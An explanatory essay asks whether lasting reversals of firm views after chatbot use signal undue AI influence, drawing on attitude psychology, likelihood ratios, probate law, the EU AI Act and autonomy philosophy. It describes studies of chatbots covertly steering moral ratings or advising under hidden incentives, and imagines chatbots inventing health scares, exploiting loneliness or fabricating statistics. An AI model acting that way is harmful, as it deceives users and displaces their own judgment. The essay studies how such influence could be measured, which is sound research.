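# Reversal of strongly held commitments as a warning sign of undue AI influence

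## What would it mean to treat an abandoned conviction as a warning sign?

Conversations with AI chatbots can change what people believe, and AI developers have begun looking for ways to tell when improper pressure caused the change. Google DeepMind (2026) has added to its safety framework an exploratory threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behavior systematically. To measure this kind of influence, researchers could record which views people hold firmly, count how many people abandon those views after talking with an AI system, and check later whether the change has lasted. An unusually high number of lasting reversals would be a warning sign of undue influence, which displaces a person's own judgment, typically by exploiting trust, dependence or vulnerability. Undue influence is much narrower than persuasion, which includes any communication, fair or unfair,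 that aims to change what someone believes or does.

A hypothetical case shows the idea's appeal and its main difficulty. A woman has been a vegetarian for twenty years and tells anyone who asks that eating meat is wrong. She talks with a chatbot every evening for a week, mostly about farming and nutrition. The following Sunday she eats a steak, and three months later she is still eating meat.

An observer who knows only this much can tell that her conduct changed after the conversations and that the change has lasted three months, but not whether the chatbot caused it. Perhaps her doctor had warned her about her iron levels, and she opened the chatbot because she was already thinking of giving up. Even if the chatbot did cause the change, it might have done so by giving her accurate information about a kind of farming that met her objections. It might just as easily have invented a health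 scare, or worked on her loneliness until she wanted to please it. She would be eating steak in each case. Lawyers and philosophers have developed tests for telling such cases apart, but applying them requires knowing how the change came about, and the proposed measurement mostly records only that it happened.

### What makes a view firm

Psychologists study firmness as "attitude strength," where an attitude is a person's evaluation of something as good or bad. In 1995 Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty defined strong attitudes by their durability and impact. A later review, *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, divides durability into persistence (stability over time) and resistance (the capacity to withstand attack), and impact into effects on behavior and effects on how a person handles relevant information.

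This definition sets a trap for anyone who wants to count reversals. If a strong attitude is one that lasts, then the vegetarian's attitude turns out not to have been strong, and no strong attitude can ever collapse in a week. Researchers escape the circle by measuring firmness before the conversation, through properties that usually go along with durability. Four of them matter most here:

- Extremity is the distance of a view from neutral. A rating of 95 out of 100 on "eating meat is wrong" is extreme; a rating of 55 is not.
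- Certainty is how sure the person is that the view is correct.
- Importance is how much the person cares about the issue.
- Moral conviction, as Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, define it, is the belief that an attitude reflects one's core feelings about fundamental issues of right and wrong.

A belief can have one of these properties without the others. A survey respondent can put 95 beside a statement about zoning law without having thought about zoning before, and would probably put something else next month. Moral conviction is the property researchers most often confuse with the others. Skitka and colleagues report that it differs, in theory and in the data, from importance and certainty, and they object to studies that use either as a stand-in. They prefer to ask people directly, typically with an item like "How much are your feelings about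 ___ connected to your core moral beliefs or convictions?", which has five answers from "not at all" to "very much". Two vegetarians with identical diets can answer very differently, since one may think killing animals is wrong and the other may just dislike meat.

There is decent evidence that views held with moral conviction are harder to change. In the experiments that Skitka and colleagues review, people with strong moral convictions kept to their position against a majority, even in public, where people usually conform. In one study of a US Supreme Court ruling on physician-assisted suicide, the strength of people's moral conviction was a better predictor of whether they accepted the decision than their earlier view of the Court's legitimacy. Luttrell and Togans (2021) followed attitudes over time and found moralized ones more stable, though the size of the effect varied by topic. But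 Skitka and colleagues also describe demoralization, in which an attitude gradually loses its moral force. This may not change behavior for a while, so the woman's twenty years without meat do not establish how strongly she held her view in the week before she opened the chatbot.

*A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) compared one-sided attitudes with ambivalent ones, which contain both favorable and unfavorable feelings. In its experiments, certainty amplified whatever effect an attitude already tended to have, rather than strengthening every attitude. A person who is sure of her view but also torn about it may therefore be easier to move than her certainty suggests.

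In the worked examples, a view counts as firm if it falls at 80 or above, or at 20 or below, on a 0–100 scale and the person either holds it with certainty or regards it as personally important. No study has established this convention.

### Why the movement of a firm view seems telling

The proposal is attractive because firm views should be the hardest to move, since they have usually survived disagreement with relatives, bad news and years of ordinary argument. If one of them gives way after a few evenings with a chatbot, something unusual seems to have acted on it. Counting reversals also has a practical advantage, because it doesn't require an agreed list of manipulative tactics and could in principle detect a tactic that nobody had thought to list.

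The inference depends on the assumption that a firm view changes only under greater pressure, and psychologists have become less confident of that. *Attitude Strength* (2023), a review of the field since the 1990s, notes that scholars once assumed virtually all persuasion techniques would work better on weak attitudes than on strong ones. Recent research suggests that some may work better on strong ones. This could happen without undue influence. For example, new evidence about animal suffering could change the mind of someone who avoids meat because animals suffer, but it might have no effect on someone who avoids meat out of habit.

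### Moving, crossing and reversing

Reports of AI persuasion often describe different events as a "change of mind", so this section uses three separate terms. A shift is any movement on a rating scale. A midpoint crossing is any change of side, even from a weakly held view; many studies call this a flip. A reversal is a move from a firm view to the opposite side of the midpoint. The table assumes that everyone who starts at 90 also meets the condition of certainty or importance.

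| Rating before and after | Points moved | Crosses 50? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 70 | 20 | No | Shift only |
| 90 to 55 | 35 | No | Shift only |
| 55 to 45 | 10 | Yes | Midpoint crossing |
| 60 to 20 | 40 | Yes | Midpoint crossing |
| 90 to 30 | 60 | Yes | Reversal |

A person who goes from 55 to 45 changes sides with hardly any change in belief, and a count of reversals would miss someone who loses most of a conviction by going from 90 to 55. Any cut-off produces oddities like these (a move from 80 to 49 qualifies, but one from 79 to 10 does not), which is a reason to publish the whole distribution of movements alongside the count. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) similarly recommends that studies of AI influence record both the direction and the magnitude of belief change.

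A recent experiment shows why it matters to distinguish a shift in moral judgment from a reversal. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discuss some of them with a chatbot covertly instructed to push each rating the other way. When the initial rating was above the midpoint of 5, the chatbot argued for leniency. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating for those acts fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and to 6.81 at the follow-up. When the initial rating was below 5, the chatbot argued for strictness, and the average among 26 people rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67. Both shifts lasted, but neither average crossed the midpoint. Some individuals probably did cross it, given how widely the follow-up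 ratings in the smaller group were spread, but the averages don't show how many did or whether any of them started with a firm view.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

"Lasting reversals are a sign of undue AI influence" packs together three claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

- AI causes more reversals than would otherwise occur. People abandon firm views for all sorts of reasons, at some base rate, and what matters is the excess reversal rate: the rate among people who use the AI system minus the rate in a comparison group. If 25 of 1,000 users reverse and 5 of 1,000 comparable non-users do, the excess is 20 per 1,000, or two percentage points.
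- The reversals last. A rating that someone gives a minute after a conversation may reflect politeness, or an argument still fresh in memory. Only a later measurement can show whether the new view has persisted.
- Reversals are likelier under undue influence than under honest argument. Without this, a large and lasting excess would show that the system is persuasive and would leave open whether it persuades by fair means.

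Researchers can test whether AI causes more reversals by randomly assigning people to an AI conversation or a comparison activity, and they can find out whether the new views last with a follow-up survey. It is harder to find out whether a reversal is a sign of undue influence. Researchers would need to compare how often people reversed firm views in two groups, one subjected to influence already known to be undue and the other to influence already known to be legitimate.

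Doctors face this problem whenever they ask what a test result is worth, and their answer carries over. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, describe the likelihood ratio, which gives how many times more likely a result is in patients with a disease than in patients without it. Here the "disease" is undue influence and the "result" is a reversal:

Likelihood ratio = P(reversal given undue influence) / P(reversal given legitimate influence)

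To update a prior suspicion after seeing a reversal, an observer multiplies the prior odds by the ratio. Suppose an observer thinks, before learning whether a user reversed a firm view, that there is a 10% chance that a chatbot's influence on the user was undue and a 90% chance that it was legitimate, which gives odds of 1 to 9. If undue influence reverses 30 firm views in 1,000 and legitimate influence reverses 10 in 1,000, the ratio is 3. Seeing a reversal then raises the odds to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance that the influence was undue. That is a reason to look more closely, but it is well short of what a finding of undue influence would require.

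If both kinds of influence reverse 30 in 1,000, the ratio is 1 and the suspicion stays at 10%. Less intuitively, it also stays at 10% if both reverse only 2 in 1,000. A reversal is then rare and startling, but it gives no information about its cause because it is equally rare under both kinds of influence. *Refining clinical diagnosis with likelihood ratios* notes that in medicine, ratios near unity "have little effect on decision-making". The ratio can also fall below 1. If honest argument reverses 30 in 1,000 and undue influence only 10, a reversal should lower the observer's suspicion to about 4%.

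That possibility is worth taking seriously, because accurate information can change many people's minds. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants talked with ChatGPT about false or unsupported political beliefs, and 29% switched from an inaccurate belief to a more accurate one. Because every participant talked with the AI, the figure doesn't show how many would have switched without it. It also doesn't separate firmly held views from weaker ones. Goel adds that it remains unclear whether AI can change attitudes rooted in identity or values, as the vegetarian's would be. Still, each reversal produced by an honest correction increases the ratio's denominator and so lowers the ratio.

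A test can also have a separate likelihood ratio for each level of its result. Crossing the midpoint of a scale, reversing a view, and holding the reversed view for three months might each carry different weight as evidence. A lasting reversal would be a stronger warning only if reversals caused by undue influence outlast honest ones. That has to be shown, since a good argument can also change a person's mind for years.

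### What researchers have measured so far

As of December 2026, no published evaluation appears to count lasting reversals of firm views, let alone treat them as a warning sign. Several measure something close. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) counts flips in belief, but it includes beliefs of any starting strength and measures them only right after the conversation. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people had advice conversations, some with a chatbot that had a hidden incentive. The main outcome was the absolute number of points each person's belief moved, so a move from 50 to 90 counts the same as a move from 90 to 50.

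*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, looks for something closer to the vegetarian's situation. Its criteria for distorted values include users who come back to say that values they adopted "didn't sit right" and who blame the AI's influence. Regret that a user attributes to a friend's advice or to her own reflection does not count. These criteria identify people who have disowned a change. They would miss someone who changed under pressure and remains content with the result, which is the kind of case that a count of lasting reversals is meant to catch.

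The closest precedent in form is *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which predates current chatbots and deals with the software that chooses what people see in a feed. It proposes training a model on records of what users saw and clicked, using it to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences, and comparing that path with a "safe" one. One candidate for the safe path is how preferences would drift if the feed showed items at random, which approximates having no recommender. The distance between the paths is how much users value the items they end up choosing, minus how much they would have valued those same items if their preferences had followed the safe path. A large distance flags the recommender for investigation. In tests on simulated users, a recommender that used reinforcement learning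 scored 35% worse on this measure than a short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than one with a built-in penalty for shifting preferences. Carroll and colleagues concede that no list of safe shifts will be complete, so the method will penalize some harmless systems.

Their baseline is drift without the system, which suits the question of whether AI causes an excess of reversals. It cannot separate honest argument from manipulation, since both differ from drift. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) instead compare the opinion change that language models produce with the change in deliberative polls, where a sample of citizens studies and discusses an issue before answering again. They argue that people in such polls change their minds mainly by recognizing reasons they endorse, and they treat a substantial divergence from the polls as grounds for concern. The polls therefore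 provide the legitimate form of influence that the likelihood ratio needs in its denominator. However, the benchmark covers political attitudes in general and does not single out people who reversed a firm view.

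## When does a change of mind count as the product of undue influence?

Courts have long had to decide whether a change of mind was the person's own, most often in disputes over wills. A typical dispute resembles the vegetarian's case. For thirty years a man tells his family that his children will inherit the house, and then, a few months before he dies, he leaves it to a neighbor he met that spring. Because he is dead and can't explain the change, a judge has to rely on the circumstances, including how far the new will departs from what he had always intended. Judges accept such a departure as evidence of undue influence, but they also look for other evidence, which is a good guide to what a count of reversals would miss.

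### Four elements in California law

California's Probate Code once used the term "undue influence" without defining it, so the San Francisco Superior Court began a study in 2009, which Quinn, Goldman and colleagues (2010) wrote up in *Undue Influence*. According to a presentation by Quinn and Heisler (2019), also titled *Undue Influence*, the study found four elements common to legal and social-service writing on the subject: the victim's characteristics, the influencer's power, the tactics, and an unfair or unnatural outcome. A statute with the same structure took effect in January 2014.

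Under that statute, section 15610.70 of the Welfare and Institutions Code, undue influence is "excessive persuasion" that overcomes a person's free will, causes the person to act or refrain from acting, and "results in inequity". A court must consider four elements, which FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* gives in full:

- Vulnerability of the victim, such as illness, impaired thinking, emotional distress, isolation or dependency, and whether the influencer knew of it or should have known.
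- Apparent authority of the influencer, for example as a relative, care provider, spiritual adviser or expert.
- Tactics, which include controlling someone's medication, sleep, information or contact with others; using affection, intimidation or coercion; and making changes in haste or secrecy.
- Equity of the result. Evidence here may include the economic consequences, whether the change suits the length and nature of the relationship, and "any divergence from the victim's prior intent or course of conduct or dealing".

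A reversal is a divergence from prior intent, so it is one of several kinds of evidence about the equity of the result. Under the statute, an inequitable result, "without more", is not sufficient to establish undue influence, so someone who could show only that a person had abandoned a firm intention would lose. A claimant can win without a reversal, because the definition also covers pressure that makes a person refrain from acting. An old man whose carer frightens him out of changing his will has a case even though the will is unchanged.

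The vegetarian's story fits parts of California's definition well. If she was lonely, and the chatbot presented itself as a nutrition expert, flattered her and invented a health scare, those facts would count towards vulnerability, authority and tactics. Eating meat after twenty years without it is also a divergence from her earlier conduct. But it is hard to see what inequity has resulted, since she has lost no money and enjoys eating meat. Legislators wrote the definition with wills, gifts and the finances of older people in mind, and a changed moral conviction has no obvious place in it. Many of the changes that a reversal count is supposed to catch would therefore fall outside the definition, even if the influence was very underhand.

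*Cal. Prob. Code § 86* (2013) carries the new statutory definition into probate cases and preserves the older common law (judge-made) meaning. Wachtel's *50 State Undue Influence Project* quotes that meaning from *Rice v. Clark*, a 2002 decision of the California Supreme Court: pressure on the making of the will "amounting in effect to coercion destroying the testator's free agency". Fairness is not part of this test, so a testator (the person making the will) may leave everything to a stranger for a bad reason or no reason, as long as the decision is the testator's own.

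### Suspicious circumstances and the burden of proof

Normally the person contesting a will has to prove undue influence, which is difficult because people who pressure a dying relative rarely do it in front of witnesses. Courts therefore let contestants argue from suspicious circumstances, and if these are serious enough, the beneficiary has to prove that the will was free of undue influence.

In California, *Rice v. Clark* requires a person contesting a will to show that the alleged influencer had a confidential relationship with the testator, took an active part in getting the will prepared or signed, and would benefit unduly from it. All About Estates, a Canadian blog on inheritance law, lists similar factors for Canada: a confidential and dominating relationship, the testator's susceptibility, some role for the confidant in making the will, and a gift to the confidant that appears unnatural.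 A change of intention might help to show that a benefit is undue or unnatural, but neither list includes it as a separate requirement.

California judges have considered changed intentions more directly when weighing the evidence as a whole. In *Estate of Lingenfelter* (1952), the state's supreme court listed several indications of undue influence, including a will that conflicts with intentions the testator expressed both before and after signing it. If a woman leaves everything to her nurse but keeps telling friends after signing that her children will inherit, that is good evidence that the will does not reflect her wishes. Two years of telling friends how glad she is about the new will would be evidence that it does. Under this indication, persistence can therefore count in the influencer's favor, whereas the proposed measurement treats a lasting reversal as more worrying than a brief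 one. Persistence should count for less if she spent those two years in the nurse's care.

*Haynes v. First National State Bank of New Jersey* (1981) is a good example of an abrupt change. Isabel Dutrow, a wealthy widow, had lived for decades with her daughter Betty and Betty's two sons, and her estate plans provided for them. Betty died in 1973. Dutrow, by then in her eighties, moved in with her other daughter, Dorcas, and began using a lawyer who also acted for Dorcas's family. Over the next few years he prepared new wills and trusts that shifted most of the estate to Dorcas's side. After Dutrow died, Betty's sons sued.

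The change was large and came soon after Dutrow moved into the home of Dorcas, who gained from it. It also had an innocent explanation, since Betty was dead and Dorcas was looking after their mother. New Jersey courts presume undue influence when a confidential relationship coincides with suspicious circumstances, even slight ones. Dutrow's dependence on Dorcas and the lawyer they shared met that standard. Ordinarily Dorcas would have had to show that undue influence was less likely than not, but the state supreme court held that the lawyer's conflict of interest required clear and convincing evidence instead. The trial judge had found that Dorcas's side had rebutted the presumption, and the supreme court sent the case back for reconsideration under the stricter standard.

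The altered plan gave the grandsons a reason to sue, but Dorcas's side had to prove its case because of the relationship and the lawyer's role. Similarly, if users reversed their commitments at an unusual rate and showed signs of depending on a chatbot, a regulator might be justified in requiring the developer to explain how the changes came about.

Suspicious circumstances alone don't prove undue influence. In *Lipper v. Weslow* (1963), 22 days before her death, Sophie Block, aged 81, signed a will that left out the children of a son who had died. Her surviving son, a lawyer, had drafted it. He lived next door, had a key to her house, disliked his dead half-brother and stood to gain. A jury found undue influence, but a Texas appeals court overturned the verdict because the evidence showed that he had an opportunity to influence her, but not that he had used it. Block had told several people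 that her daughter-in-law and grandchildren neglected her, which gave the court evidence that she had her own reason for the will, whether or not the complaint was fair.

### What clinicians look for, and whether it works

Courts often ask psychiatrists and psychologists how vulnerable a testator was. To help with these assessments, a subcommittee of the International Psychogeriatric Association tried to agree on risk factors. *The wills of older people* (Peisah, Finkel and colleagues, 2008) presents the resulting "red flags" in three groups. Social or environmental factors include dependency, isolation, family conflict and recent bereavement. Psychological and physical factors include dementia, delirium, mood disorders, substance abuse, physical disability and deathbed wills. Legal factors include a will that a beneficiary instigated, unnatural provisions, and provisions out of keeping with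 the person's previous wishes. Wachtel's *Undue Influence of Older Adults* lists another legal factor from the same paper, simultaneous changes to other documents such as powers of attorney.

A reversal is therefore also on the clinicians' list. However, the list records what experts agreed on after comparing their experience across several legal systems, and agreement is weak evidence that a factor distinguishes undue from legitimate influence. No published study appears to have measured the likelihood ratio of any of these red flags by comparing wills that resulted from undue influence with wills that did not. Wachtel concludes that people who meet more factors are more vulnerable. This is plausible, but without the ratios nobody knows whether five flags should worry a court much more than two, particularly because several of them tend to occur together in people who are old and ill.

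Such a study would be hard to do well. Researchers would need to know which wills were the product of undue influence, and the obvious source is court judgments. But judges decide partly by looking for the same red flags, so the flags would seem to predict undue influence even if they had no connection with it. Another difficulty is that many of the flags are also good reasons to change a will. Bereavement leaves a person vulnerable, but it also removes an heir, as it did for Isabel Dutrow. *Assessing Undue Influence*, a guide for mental health experts, credits the California statute with making the meaning of undue influence clearer. A clearer definition helps experts look for the same things, but it can't show how often they are right.

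Anyone trying to validate a count of AI-related reversals would face the same two difficulties. But experimenters, unlike probate researchers, can assign the influence themselves, so they know which participants received which kind.

### The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if certain conditions hold. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". This must lead people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited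 AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, all of these conditions must hold at once, with a plausible causal link between them. Breaches can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban has applied since February 2025, but the European Commission noted in a later review that the rules for enforcing it would apply only from 2 August 2026. Enforcement is only just starting. In September 2026 Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had finished its first inspections for prohibited practices. An amending regulation, in force since July 2026, added prohibitions on AI-generated sexual material but left the manipulation ban the same in substance, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The guidelines,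 first published in February 2025, are not binding, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) reserves authoritative interpretation for the EU's Court of Justice.

A count of reversals would be most useful for testing the condition that people took a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The excess reversal rate estimates how many people changed sides because of the system. The European Commission accepts information about a system's effect on real-life behavior as relevant to the causal link, but excludes changes that come from outside the system, such as unforeseeable events in a user's personal life. A comparison group also serves to exclude such changes. Authorities don't need a rate, though. The Commission's guidelines borrow from consumer law the concept of the "average" person whom a practice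 is likely to affect, and they add that this is not a statistical test, so nobody has to prove that a given percentage of people were misled.

The guidelines describe impairment as a substantially reduced ability to make informed and autonomous decisions, including when forming opinions and beliefs. An informed decision requires understanding the options, their risks and benefits, and the possible effects of the AI system itself. Lawful persuasion is open about what the system is doing, gives accurate information and leaves the person able to evaluate it. Someone can abandon a twenty-year conviction with their ability to make such decisions fully intact, and serious impairment can occur without any change of mind.

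The harm condition narrows the ban further. Long-lasting or irreversible harm typically counts as significant, however long the change in belief lasts. In one example in the guidelines, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. Its users may permanently change a long-standing habit, but the system falls outside the ban because it is not likely to harm them significantly. In another example, a well-being chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them into dangerous amounts of exercise. That system is prohibited even if its provider never meant any harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* likewise stresses that the ban does not require an intention to manipulate. A chatbot could therefore be covered even if its model picked up manipulative techniques from training data without anyone intending it.

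Like the California statute, Article 5(1)(a) requires both a bad process and a bad result. A reversal helps to show the result in California and causation in the EU, but it doesn't show under either law that the process was bad. Neither law is likely to help the vegetarian, because nothing very harmful happened to her. Someone might still think that the chatbot wronged her, and that her new view of meat isn't really hers. Philosophers of autonomy have tried to work out when that thought is correct.

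### Mele, Christman and the appeal to present endorsement

The simplest approach is to ask people whether they stand by their new values. It draws on Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". People sometimes disown their desires, as a smoker does when he craves a cigarette and wishes he didn't. On this approach, roughly, a desire is a person's own when she wants it to be the one that moves her to act. That depends only on what she wants now, so how she came to have the desire doesn't matter.

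That conclusion may sound hasty, but it has some support. Nobody chooses their upbringing, and most people's earliest values came from parents who did not argue for them. If an unchosen origin disqualified a value, hardly anyone would have values of their own. It is also easy to measure whether someone endorses a value now, since a researcher only has to ask.

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele describes a case meant to show that endorsement is not enough. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over years of careful reflection. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. Persuasion fails, so he secretly hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's competing values overnight and install Ann's. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy, reflects on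 her new priorities and finds that she approves of them completely. The argument has four steps:

1. Ann's devotion to philosophy is her own.
2. Beth now has the same values as Ann and endorses them just as fully.
3. Beth's devotion is not her own.
4. Therefore something other than present values and endorsement determines whether a value is one's own, and the relevant difference between Ann and Beth is how they came by theirs.

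Most of the disagreement is about step 3. Frankfurt was prepared to deny it, because he held that people who fully identify with the motives behind their actions are responsible for them, whatever caused that identification. A defender of this position can still agree that the dean did something terrible by destroying values that the old Beth had spent years developing. That would explain the reader's discomfort even if the new Beth's values are truly hers. This reply has some force, but it is awkward for anyone worried about AI, because the more completely a system remade its users, the less there would be to object to in the people they had become.

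Another objection is that history doesn't matter at all to whether a person's values are her own. Suppose that a person came into existence a minute ago with a mind exactly like Ann's. It seems odd to deny that her values are her own merely because she has no past. Mele's position can accommodate her, because it requires the absence of a particular kind of history. Roughly, a value is not a person's own if it bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, she cannot in practice get rid of it, and she did not arrange the bypassing herself. Endorsing the value does not make it her own if the endorsement comes from the same uninvited process. The person who came into existence a minute ago had no such capacities to bypass when she acquired her values.

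Mele's requirement is that a bypass has made the value impossible for her to get rid of. Durability alone is not enough, because people cannot get rid of many of their own values either. A loving father could not stop caring about his children by deciding to, and nobody would take this as a sign that he was brainwashed. Conversation is also a much less clear-cut case than overnight brainwashing. A chatbot works through sentences that the user reads and can reject, so any bypassing would be partial. Perhaps it would exploit exhaustion or loneliness until she stops weighing what she reads.

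John Christman's test also concerns history, but from the person's own point of view. In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), he proposed that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development while attending to the process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her ability to reflect must also have been uninhibited, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he emphasized alienation. A person is alienated from a value if, after reflecting on how it arose, she would feel and judge that she could not accept it as part of her life story.

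This captures a common and sensible reaction. If the vegetarian learned that the chatbot had made up the health scare, she would probably feel that her new diet rested on a trick. The European Commission describes manipulation in a similar way, as leading people to decisions they might not have made "if they were fully aware of the influences at play". It also says that a language-learning program that used subliminal techniques openly, with its users' free and informed consent, would not be manipulative. Mele's account gives the same result, because it makes an exception for bypassing that people arrange themselves. Researchers can partly apply Christman's test by telling participants about a chatbot's aims and methods and asking what they make of their new views.

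One difficulty is deciding whether the person's reaction before or after the change should count. Before her week with the chatbot, the vegetarian might have objected to any process that would end with her eating steak, even a completely honest one. Afterwards she might excuse almost any process that led her there. Christman relies on reflection across a variety of conditions to correct for this, which helps when a person's judgment is temporarily clouded but helps less when the influence has changed the standards she judges by.

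### Three changes of mind

The tests give different results when applied to the same people. In the table, "passes" means that the new view counts as the person's own under that test. The bottom row gives the result of a simple count of lasting reversals, assuming that each person began with a firm view.

| Test | Religious conversion | Argued out of a false belief | New values that approve of their own implantation |
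|---|---|---|---|
| Present endorsement | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Christman | Depends on how it happened | Passes | Passes, unless her reflection counts as impaired |
| Mele | Depends on how it happened | Passes | Fails |
| Count of lasting reversals | Counted | Counted | Counted |

Present endorsement accepts all three people and the reversal count flags all three, so neither of them can separate the cases.

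The first case is a committed atheist who attends a friend's church for a year and then asks for baptism. If she learned the full history of her conversion, she would probably find only that her friend had hoped and prayed for it, which she already knew, so she passes Christman's test. If she learned instead that members had befriended her on instructions and reported her doubts to a leader, she might well feel alienated from her new faith and so fail the test. Mele's test is harder to apply, because some sincere converts describe a sudden experience and no weighing of reasons. If every change that skips deliberation counts as a bypass, these converts fail the test, and so do people who fall in love. If such experiences can be part of a person's ordinary capacities, whoever applies the test has to decide which sudden changes are ordinary.

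In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), the English Court of Appeal decided a case about religious influence without ruling on anyone's faith. Mary Allcard had joined an Anglican sisterhood, taken vows of poverty and obedience, and given its superior about £7,000. The rules forbade her to seek outside advice without the superior's permission. She left in 1879 and sued in 1885 for what remained of the money. The court found no fault in the superior's conduct, but held that gifts made under such rules were open to challenge because Allcard had no independent advice. She still lost, as two of the three judges thought she had accepted the gifts by waiting about six years after leaving. Her acceptance carried weight because she was by then free of the sisterhood and could consult anyone she liked. This suggests that the endorsement test would work better if people were asked once they were out of reach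 of the influence.

Suppose a man is certain that vaccines cause autism. A chatbot shows him that a journal retracted the best-known study behind the claim, and takes him through the much larger studies that found no link. He changes his mind and doesn't change it back. His change of mind passes every test in the table, because the evidence persuaded him through his own reasoning and he would not object if he learned exactly what the chatbot did. It would still count as a lasting reversal.

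If the chatbot had also invented a statistic, and that statistic had convinced him, his new belief would be as accurate as in the original case, so a Californian court would still find no inequity and a European regulator would still find no harm. He might now fail Christman's test, since he could well resent the deception when he found out. Mele's test would give no clear answer, because a lie mostly works by giving someone false information to reason from, rather than by bypassing their reasoning.

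The hardest case is a variation on Beth in which the brainwashers also convince her that secretly remaking one's colleagues is an excellent practice. When she finds out what the dean did, she thanks him. She reflects on it repeatedly, calmly and with full information, and never feels alienated. To show that she fails Christman's test, a critic has to argue that her reflection is impaired because the implanted values guide it. But the atheist who converted also judges her conversion by the values it gave her. Separating the two women requires an independent account of which processes damage a person's ability to reflect, and supplying that account is the main difficulty. Beth does fail Mele's test, which disregards approval that comes from the bypass itself. But interviewing her would not be enough to apply that test, because the result depends on what happened that night.

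Real people may come closer to this than the science-fiction setting implies. In *Unlearning Agency*, Metz discusses members of the Heaven's Gate cult who volunteered for castration because of their beliefs. They seemed to harm themselves while doing what they said they wanted. Metz argues that cults can undermine a person's sense of self and competence as an agent. If he is right, wholehearted endorsement might sometimes be a symptom of that damage. Measures based on regret, such as the criteria in *Who's in Charge?*, would not detect the damage in such a person.

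### Where a reversal fits

Present endorsement tests outcome, because it depends only on the state a person ends up in. The equity of the result in California and significant harm in the EU also concern outcomes. Tactics, impaired decision-making and bypassing concern process, as does Christman's test, although it relies on the person's own verdict on that process. A reversal is evidence about outcome, because it is the difference between a person's states before and after the influence. Present endorsement is the only one of these legal and philosophical tests that requires no inquiry into process, and it would find that almost no one whose reversal had lasted was unduly influenced.

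Probate courts rely on outcomes partly because they have little other evidence. The conversations that mattered took place in private, and one of the participants is dead. Conversations with a chatbot usually leave a transcript, so an investigator can often check whether the system made up facts, claimed expertise it lacked, exploited a user's loneliness or discouraged her from talking to anyone else. To find out how isolated she was, or whether she was still weighing what she read after several evenings, the investigator would also have to ask her and the people who know her. Nobody can do this for millions of users, so a count of reversals could help decide whose conversations to examine first.

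## How often do people abandon firm views without any AI?

A count of reversals can show whose conversations deserve a closer look only if we know how often people abandon firm views for ordinary reasons. If 6 in 1,000 firm views among chatbot users collapse every three months, that is unremarkable when the ordinary rate is 5 in 1,000 but alarming when it is 1 in 10,000.

Nobody appears to have published a figure for how often people ordinarily abandon firm views over a few weeks or months. The closest evidence comes from panel surveys, in which the same people answer the same questions more than once. These surveys suggest that people often change their answers, but usually without having changed their minds.

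### Changed answers

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Converse (1964) analyzed interviews in which American voters answered the same policy questions about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side both times, when 10 would have done so by chance. Over three rounds of interviews, the first answer was as good a predictor of the third as the second was. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second answer should have predicted the third better than the first did.

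Converse concluded that the public contained a hard core with fixed opinions and a large remainder who answered more or less at random. If so, 13 in 20 means that about 6 people have a real view and 14 are guessing, 7 of whom land on the same side again by luck. The model almost perfectly fitted answers to a question about the roles of government and private enterprise in areas like housing and electrical power, on which he thought less than 20% of the electorate had a settled view. It fitted other questions a little less well, which he attributed to a small group of people who had really changed their minds.

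Achen, in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed inconsistent answers to the survey questions instead. He estimated how vague the wording and answer categories were, and found that this could account for nearly all the inconsistency in the main earlier study. A voter whose opinion hasn't changed still has to guess what "fewer services" means, and may guess differently next time.

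Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, doubted that most people have a single opinion to measure. They argued that people have reasons for both sides of an issue and answer based on whichever reasons come to mind. Their examples come from a panel surveyed in January and June 1980. Of those who wanted to try hard to get along with Russia in January, about 12% favored a tougher approach by June, and about 24% of the tougher group had switched the other way. On cutting government services, the figures were about 11% and 20%. Some of these people may have reconsidered, but longer panels suggest that almost all such movement is random.

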